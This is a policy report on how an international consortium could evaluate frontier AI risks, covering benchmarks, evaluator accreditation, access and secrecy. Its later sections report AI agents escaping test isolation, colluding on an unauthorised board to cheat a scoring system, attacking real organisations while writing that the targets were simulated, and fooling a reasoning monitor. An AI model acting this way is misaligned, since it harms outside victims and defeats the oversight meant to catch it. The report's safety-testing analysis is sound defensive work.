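A longer time horizon does not translate directly into ability at ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmark scores with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times what Google reported. Real research is messier than a test with clear instructions, and METR has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Even within the test, a tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same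 amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A model that scores near the maximum on a test for dangerous abilities may still be unable to cause serious harm, but evaluators can no longer use that test to rule the harm out.

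### How experts rank the risks

Where tests are weak, a consortium would have to rely partly on expert opinion to set its priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

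For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or rights on a comparable scale. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks and once assuming that those bodies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average answers for the five risks that the experts rated most severe without new safeguards.

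| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are too close together to support a strict ranking. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. In judging severity, the experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

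In these estimates, a $100 billion loss and a million deaths both count as catastrophic. The loss is much easier to imagine within five years, so a 20% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 20% chance of mass death. The experts were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than others and often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Most of them (79%) came from Europe or North America, which also matters for an international body.

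The survey also doesn't cover whether testing would help with each risk, which a consortium would need to know. For example, competition between developers ranks near the top, but no test of a model can measure it. A consortium would have to consider both how severe each risk is and how likely a test is to change what somebody does.

### Why one score means different risk in different countries

The same model can be much more dangerous in one country than in another. Suppose attackers use a model against 1,000 organisations in each of two countries, and the model raises their success rate against out-of-date software from 10% to 50%. If 5% of organisations in the first country run such software, the model adds 20 successful attacks there. If 60% do in the second, it adds 240, which is twelve times as many, even though the model's test result is the same.

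Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure such differences. They divide a society's condition into three parts:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health.
- Coping capacity is what a society can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and security specialists.
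- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

They suggest measurable indicators for cyber risks and for chemical and biological risks. They considered adding loss of control but left it out, because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's readiness for it.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia and found specific weaknesses, including gaps in the cybersecurity workforce and in stockpiles for health emergencies. They did not give the country a total score because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough, many of the available figures are rankings against other countries, and they found no cybersecurity index with sufficiently detailed data. The framework can help a government decide what to fix, but a consortium cannot yet use it to judge that a model is safe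 enough for one country and not for another.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such assessments to adjust their safeguards to different countries. That would work less well for harms that cross borders. A developer can make a model refuse more requests from users in a country with weak computer security, but attackers can strike that country from elsewhere. An epidemic that starts where hospitals are weakest can also reach countries with good ones, so every country has a stake in how prepared the least prepared one is.

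### A narrow or a broad remit

A narrow consortium would test for a few catastrophic risks, most likely biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and perhaps AI-accelerated research. Tests for these already exist, and a bad result often points to something the developer can change, such as a safeguard or who has access. Developers already set thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities in their safety frameworks. Governments with very different politics can also agree that they want to prevent epidemics and power grid collapses, but they would find it much harder to agree on what counts as manipulation or how much power one company or ruling party should have.

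Gruetzemacher and colleagues favour a broad remit, partly because outside evaluators in 2023 seemed to study only extreme risks. Another reason was that they found little evaluation of harms that arise from AI's interaction with political and economic forces, apart from work on economics and education. They also want third-party evaluations at all three layers, partly because they suspect that leaving misuse to application developers and social effects to outsiders would let AI laboratories avoid responsibility for both.

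The Delphi results support their concern. Even with practical safeguards, five risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10%, and three of them (concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm) would fall outside a narrow remit. A consortium that tests only what is easy to test could also leave the public believing that the other risks are small.

Measuring a risk is more useful when those who receive the result can reduce it. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards built into a model cannot resolve concentrated power or unequal gains, which call for competition policy, labour protections and other rules. Testing a model before release would achieve little against these risks. Regular figures on employment, AI use and access to computing power would be more helpful to the governments that make those rules.

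The evidence therefore favours different duties for different risks. A consortium could require tests before release for the few risks where a test can reveal danger and a developer can respond, and collect data after release on the rest. The main weakness of this arrangement is that new models create urgent deadlines, so testing them could use up all of the members' staff and money unless they reserve some for risks that arise from slow social change.

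## Who tests which model: sorting, assignment and accreditation

After choosing which risks to evaluate, a consortium has to decide which models need the closest testing, who will test them, and how to recognise a competent tester. Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose one procedure for making these decisions. It is meant to serve their three objectives for the consortium: linking developers, testers and regulators; setting standards quickly; and advising governments on who is fit to test.

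### The procedure proposed in 2023

A developer first applies to the consortium to train a new model. The consortium then sorts the planned model into one of two groups, mainly by how much computation the training will take. Researchers call this training compute and count it in operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Models above a threshold are *frontier* systems, and those below it that are still advanced enough to need thorough testing are *fringe* systems.

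Evaluators would test frontier and fringe systems with equal rigour for known dangers. They would also red-team frontier systems repeatedly during training to search for dangers that nobody has yet defined. Fringe systems would not need this search, because evaluators would have developed the tests for them when models of that size were at the frontier. Commercial testing platforms could do much of the fringe testing, which would free the most skilled people for frontier systems.

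The consortium would divide the tests of each frontier system among several evaluators according to their strengths, partly so that one could catch what another missed. Each evaluator would write a report recommending approval or rejection.

Unexpected findings would change the tests. If evaluators discovered that a frontier model could copy itself out of its developer's network, the consortium would warn other evaluators and developers, help them agree on a response, such as a pause in training, and write a standard test for the ability. Founding members would have to set the first standards by consensus, but later ones would come from the testing. Once models reached a new level of danger, models of the older size would become fringe systems, and evaluators would routinely give them the self-copying test.

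Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed the consortium in *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (2023) and presented the idea at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Nobody has set up the consortium, and it is unclear how much of their six-step plan for creating it they carried out.

### Regulatory markets

The theory behind the plan comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Hadfield and Clark, who first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), start from the problems that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies, which have the skill, would make political choices without answering to voters.

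In a regulatory market, a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies must hire a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator that misses the government's target can lose its licence, which should deter regulators from competing by being lenient. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this model by proposing competing private bodies that would write standards and evaluations for frontier developers.

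Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license companies whose tests justify high confidence that attackers cannot use a model to make such weapons more easily. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine licence holders often at first, and add specific measures as the science improved.

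A government needs the experts because biological attacks, unlike car accidents, are too rare for it to judge evaluators by counting them. In the earlier example, an AI model raised the expected number of successful attacks from 0.01 to 0.05 a year. If a careless evaluator approved that model, there would still be a 61% chance of no successful attack in the next ten years, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the evaluator was good.

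Political scientists describe regulation through a go-between as a chain from regulator to intermediary to target. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add a link, so that the chain runs from government to consortium to evaluator to developer. The consortium certifies evaluators, and governments can require developers to pass those evaluators' tests before releasing a model. The extra link saves each government from licensing evaluators itself. It also makes it easier to avoid responsibility when a dangerous model passes the tests, since the government can blame the consortium, the consortium can blame the evaluator, and the evaluator can blame the developer for giving it too little access.

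Regulatory markets also work less well when there are few companies to regulate. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. The hub in the earlier example, with eight frontier developers and ten evaluators, would have more testers to oversee than developers. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market, because each private regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them.

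### Choosing the evaluator

Hadfield and Clark would let companies choose their regulator and rely on governments to catch lenient ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider two ways to rely less on this government oversight. In the first, the consortium would certify only a limited number of evaluators for each type of risk, perhaps starting with biology, cyberattack and ethical concerns. Expert panels with no conflicts of interest would award the certificates, so evaluators would have to compete by developing better methods. In the second, the consortium would assign the work and evaluators would have to accept it, so someone would also have to set the fees.

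Assignment is the more direct protection. If three evaluators hold biology certificates and the developer can choose among them, it can still pick the most lenient. If the consortium chooses instead, an evaluator doesn't get more work by being lenient.

Developers now make these arrangements themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company. When METR assessed the company in October 2026, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. If the consortium assigned evaluators, it could set such terms once for all of them, and they would have less reason to accept weak terms to get access.

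Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggest keeping evaluators anonymous, so that they could reject a model without fear of losing future work from its developer. They doubt that this is realistic, because evaluators and developers know one another well and evaluators would have to hide what they specialise in. Anonymity would be even harder if few organisations were certified. With only three certified to test for biological risks, a developer guessing at random would have a one in three chance of being right. Evaluators who work inside the company could not be anonymous. Assigning evaluators to developers removes much of the need for anonymity, since a developer could no longer punish an evaluator by hiring another.

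### Sorting by compute, capability or release

Gruetzemacher and colleagues made compute the main sorting factor because a system's size was a good guide to its abilities in 2023, and they expected to add or reweight factors as the technology changed. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, which is useful in a procedure that starts with an application.

Training compute has since become a much poorer guide. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest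 models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

If a consortium had set its threshold at 10^26 operations, it would have classed most of these models as fringe systems, and nobody would have had to search them for new dangers. Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A threshold low enough to include that later model would also include many weaker models that use compute less efficiently. Cheaper training also makes it less likely that the cost of computing will keep the number of frontier developers small, as the proposal expects.

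Another measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

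Measured capability is a more direct way to sort models by danger. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, but both 90% confidence intervals include 146. A threshold of 146 would have classed o3 as a frontier system and Gemini as a fringe system, although the data could not confidently place either model above or below it. A general index also cannot show whether a model is unusually good at a particular subject, such as biology, and nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists.

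Sorting by release would concentrate testing on the models that most people use. But companies can release one model in several forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Sorting by release would therefore put more testing into Fable, even though a Mythos user can do more harm.

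A rule based on release would also miss models that companies use only internally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. 机器之心 reports that by December Anthropic had disclosed results for three newer unreleased models, the latest of which was well ahead of its best public model.

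### Where company safety levels stand

The 2023 proposal combined its compute threshold with Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, in which each higher level represents a greater risk of catastrophe and requires stricter precautions. Evaluators would test models at one level for warning signs of the next, which the developer would have to define in advance.

Anthropic still used the ladder in early 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 at level 3. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision but warned that the process behind it was breaking down. By September, Anthropic was rating each danger separately in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It rated the risk from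 automated AI research as low.

A single frontier group does not suit such results, because a model can be at the frontier of one danger and well behind it on another. The levels also change too often for an outside body to adopt them. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its safety policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Other companies set thresholds in their own frameworks, so a consortium could not use one set of levels for every developer.

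A consortium would do better to use several measures at different times. Compute and early forecasts could determine which developers must apply. Quick tests during training could then sort each developer's model separately for each risk. The deadline for full testing could depend on when the developer's own staff start using the model, which may be long before release.

### One model from application to release

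The table follows an imagined model called Heron through the procedure. The durations are assumptions, since the proposal gives none.

| Weeks | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whether to apply to train Heron | Developer |
| 1–2 | Whether Heron is a frontier or fringe system | Consortium |
| 3–4 | Which evaluators test for which risks | Consortium |
| 5–16 | Whether to continue training after each round of red teaming | Developer, using evaluators' findings |
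| 17–22 | Whether to recommend approval or rejection | Each evaluator |
| 23–26 | Whether to allow release, after any repairs and retests | Regulator if the law requires approval, otherwise the developer |
| 27–30 | Whether to adopt a new standard | Consortium members |

Training Heron will take 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the consortium's threshold of 10^26. But small trial runs suggest it will outperform every released model, so the consortium classes it as a frontier system anyway. The consortium assigns two evaluators to each of four risks.

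In week 20, one of the two cyber evaluators finds that Heron can disable a common type of security software and recommends rejection. The other team misses this and recommends approval. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no rule for settling such disagreements. If one rejection were enough to block a release, a single team's false alarm could be very expensive, but if a majority had to agree, the consortium could ignore a danger that only one team was skilled enough to find. In this case, the regulator waits while the developer adds a safeguard and both teams retest the model. Heron reaches the public in week 26, ten weeks after training ended, and the consortium turns the finding into a standard test a month later.

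### When models arrive faster than testers can work

Some developers now produce a new version in about ten weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, published the system card for Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September, and announced the next version about ten weeks after that, on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Five developers that each released a model every ten weeks would produce 26 a year. If each model needed eight teams for six weeks, as Heron did in weeks 17 to 22, testing it would take 48 team-weeks. A consortium that had issued three certificates for each of the four risks would have twelve teams. If each team worked 48 weeks a year, they could test twelve models, leaving fourteen waiting at the end of the year. A model that joined the queue then would wait about fourteen months. These figures exclude red teaming during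 training, which would occupy the same people.

Assigning one team to each risk would double capacity to 24 models a year, but Heron's dangerous ability came to light only because a second team tested for it. The consortium could also raise capacity by testing upgrades less fully. If two of every three releases were upgrades that took a quarter of the usual work, the average model would need half as much testing, and capacity would also be 24. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether a model adapted from a frontier system should count as frontier or fringe.

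But upgrades are not always minor. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. A shorter set of tests would therefore have to include the abilities most likely to have improved. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggest bringing in academics when demand is high, but the academics would need security clearance and training beforehand.

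### What accreditation can certify

In an established field, a laboratory can earn accreditation by measuring samples whose correct values are known. Frontier AI has few such samples. A consortium can still check whether an evaluator is financially independent, keeps models secure, records its methods and gets the same result when it repeats a test. These checks would exclude careless organisations, but they would not show that an evaluator can find a danger nobody has described. The need to find such dangers is the main reason for testing frontier systems differently.

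Existing AI standards have similar limits. Hadfield and Clark note that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a company to have a policy, set objectives and assess impacts, but leaves the technical details to the company. A Chinese standard for generative AI is much more specific. It requires at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. Anyone can check compliance with this standard, but Hadfield and Clark say its effect on the quality of AI systems is unknown.

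A consortium could test evaluators more directly by building a model with hidden flaws and seeing how many they find. If it planted twenty flaws and a team found fourteen, the best estimate of the team's detection rate would be 70%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 88%. A mediocre team and an excellent one could easily get the same score. The test would also cover only flaws that somebody had already imagined. Each certificate would therefore have to cover only a particular kind of test for a particular risk, and expire quickly as models changed.

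Limiting the number of certificates could entrench the first organisations to receive them. Evaluators need experience with frontier models to earn a certificate, but may be unable to get that experience without one. Newcomers could start with accreditation for fringe systems, though this would not teach them to search for unknown dangers. The consortium could also let a newcomer test a frontier model alongside certified teams, without counting the newcomer's recommendation.

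Scarcity would also make it harder to punish a bad evaluator. In the example above, withdrawing one of the three certificates for a risk would cut capacity from twelve models a year to eight, so the consortium might hesitate. Hadfield and Clark insist that the threat of losing a licence has to be realistic, and they cite two failures of oversight. Credit rating agencies had no formal government supervision before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation authority's supervision of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX disasters.

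If the consortium assigns the work, it has little need to limit the number of evaluators, because developers could not choose the most lenient one. The consortium could certify every team that met a high standard and give the best teams the hardest models.

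## Access, secrecy and safe testing

Evaluators can study only what a developer lets them see. Greater access lets them answer harder questions but also exposes more secrets. Testing a model without its safeguards can also endanger outsiders.

### Five levels of access

An evaluator using the public interface tests the same model that customers use, which is enough to check whether the product's safeguards stop dangerous requests. Suppose Heron, the imagined model from the earlier example, refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with a chemical weapon. The evaluator learns that the safeguards usually work, but not how much Heron could help without them, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered. Evaluators also cannot test unreleased models through the public interface.

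To measure Heron's knowledge, the evaluator needs a version without refusal training, which trains a model to decline harmful requests. The developer may also have to switch off separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. If this version answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly, anyone who gets around Heron's safeguards can get the same information. Testing this version does not measure how well those safeguards work or how the released model would behave.

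Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and logs record what they do. Evaluators can use both to investigate why a model acted as it did, for example whether it failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it held back on purpose. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including this raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But such records can be misleading. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined after an incident at OpenAI were fakes.

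The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Evaluators with the weights can also retrain the model, which may bring out hidden abilities, and study its internal activity. Anthropic studied this activity in its model Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked real computers while writing that they were simulated. The analysis only weakly suggested a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state, so even complete access to a model may not settle what it "believed". The weights also don't show how a company uses the model or responds to warnings.

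Evaluators placed inside the company can investigate those questions by talking to staff and reading internal records. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and workspace. However, embedded evaluators learn about only one company and depend on it for future access. They may also be unable to publish the evidence behind their conclusions.

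### What evaluators want from companies

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation on 18 September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for such arrangements. It contains five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. Besides the limits on ownership, business ties and payment described earlier, they should disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
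2. Each company should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence. The company may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
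4. Companies should not retaliate, for example with lawsuits, when evaluators use reasonable methods and reach unflattering conclusions. Evaluators also need funding that would survive such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, but with exceptions for customers' data.

The third and fifth conditions are in tension, because evaluators who see more secrets have more that a company may want to redact. "Intellectual property" could cover almost everything evaluators learn about how the company trains models. Many signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from wider access, although the conditions would bind those organisations too. The signatories want embedded evaluation to supplement public transparency and other outside research, not replace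 them.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access does not guarantee useful results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that access may produce little evidence, because companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She therefore wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent. She concedes that trade secrets and lack of staff time make full openness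 impossible. METR's own report on the OpenAI incident described its methods but left out the prompts.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tested these ideas in practice when it studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR's list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes data on the main stages of training, the computing power each used, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

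The published evidence for a doubling of pace relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

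METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But it found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks are especially important because they could determine whether the acceleration continues. METR saw none that would prevent further acceleration, but the public cannot examine the analysis behind that conclusion. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

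Bot Mutiny also describes two threats to METR's independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR learned from a confidential Anthropic report what no test of a public model could have revealed. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled the pace. The confidential version expressed less certainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the confidential version.

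The difference matters because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of pace that AI has plausibly caused. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had less access for its earlier reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on one internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but requested no redactions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*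 (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the October arrangement. METR could find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument from documents, but it needed inside access to make its own estimate.

### Secrets that cross borders

Each kind of secret would be harder to share in an international consortium, because its members would include rival developers and foreign governments. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, and those developers could be fellow members of a consortium. Even an independent evaluator may work with several governments. METR, for example, is a partner of the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so a developer would need to know what information METR could pass on.

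Governments also keep parts of their testing secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a US executive order that created a classified process for testing AI's cyber capabilities. If a model meets a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers for access up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners". An evaluator in another country would not know the threshold, so it could not tell whether its results agreed with the American ones. Export law may also prevent a developer from sending weights or technical details to a foreign evaluator.

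More copies of the weights give thieves more targets. If each site holding a copy has an independent 1% chance of theft each year, the annual risk of at least one theft is 1% with one site and about 10.5% with eleven. Attackers already target evaluators. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key to public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

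Publishing results can also be dangerous. A detailed report on how a model could help someone develop a biological weapon could show attackers which steps to ask it about, but without those details other scientists cannot check the test.

### Ways to share less

Testing on the developer's premises keeps the weights and most records where they are. The evaluators would have to travel, and the developer would control their equipment and schedule. For the investigation at OpenAI, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on one week of the models' activity.

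A consortium could split its test set, publishing some questions to explain its method and keeping the rest secret so that developers could not train on them. But if the test runs on a developer's computers, the developer may see the secret questions. Suppose the consortium writes 300 secret questions and uses a different 100 for each new model. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks would see them all within 30 weeks. Using fewer questions at a time also makes the results less precise. If a model answers 70% correctly, the margin of error is about nine percentage points with 100 questions and five with 300.

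National teams with security clearance could run tests based on classified threats and share only the results. Other countries would have to trust those results. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the US National Security Agency both sets the standards for the classified tests and decides which models meet them, so no outside expert can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the process. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, but using them would add time and cost, and they would still work for US agencies.

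Tiered reports give different readers different amounts of detail. The developer and its home government might receive everything, consortium members a restricted version, and the public a summary. In a small-scale precedent, METR (2025) saw private evidence behind an Anthropic report on sabotage risks and judged the public version's redactions justified on balance. But a summary can leave the wrong impression, as Anthropic's August report did about the pace of its research. To prevent this, an evaluator who has read the full report could certify that every shorter version supports the same conclusion. Writing and checking three versions would take longer, and every additional reader of the restricted version would increase the risk of a leak.

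For most tests, a consortium could work on the developer's premises and issue tiered reports, since neither requires a copy of the model's weights to leave the building. It would need security-cleared national teams only where the threat itself is secret, and it should state that other members cannot check those teams' results.

### When a test does the harm

Evaluators often need to remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, which makes the test dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's real systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that should have worked separately used an unauthorised message board. They developed a way to cheat on the test within four hours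 and spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. According to noze, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. An outside partner had built all the test environments. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

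| Model under test | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's systems | Stopped once it realised that the target was real |
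| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task | Anthropic has published only a preliminary assessment |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because it thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When its researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

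Government testers can also cause incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Such incidents are rare per test but can still happen often. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a consortium that tested twelve models a year with 10,000 similar runs each would have about five harmful runs a year. The true number could be much higher or lower because it depends on how many test environments have the same fault. For example, four of Anthropic's six harmful runs came from a single exercise.

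### Rules for safer tests

These incidents suggest that a consortium would need four safeguards before it tested a dangerous model.

First, someone other than the builder of a test environment should verify its isolation by trying to reach the internet from inside it before each series of tests and after every change. Telling a model that it has no connection is not a substitute, and in Anthropic's tests it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The instructions should also specify which systems a model may attack. Because OpenAI's models broke through isolation that was actually in place, evaluators also need a second barrier and a way to shut down the test.

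Staff also need to monitor tests while they run. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so live monitoring could have given staff time to intervene, but neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the problem for months. Anthropic later tested new monitors, and those that blocked dangerous actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards failed to flag Mythos 5's attack because it treated as true the model's written statements that it was in a simulation. Monitors should therefore check network traffic and other records that the model cannot alter.

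Notification should begin as soon as staff find credible signs of an intrusion. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found suspicious records, and identified three incidents the next day. It notified its partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions, so they could not have started repairs. A consortium could set a 24-hour limit for warning victims, the developer and anyone else who used the same test environment, even if the investigation was incomplete. METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

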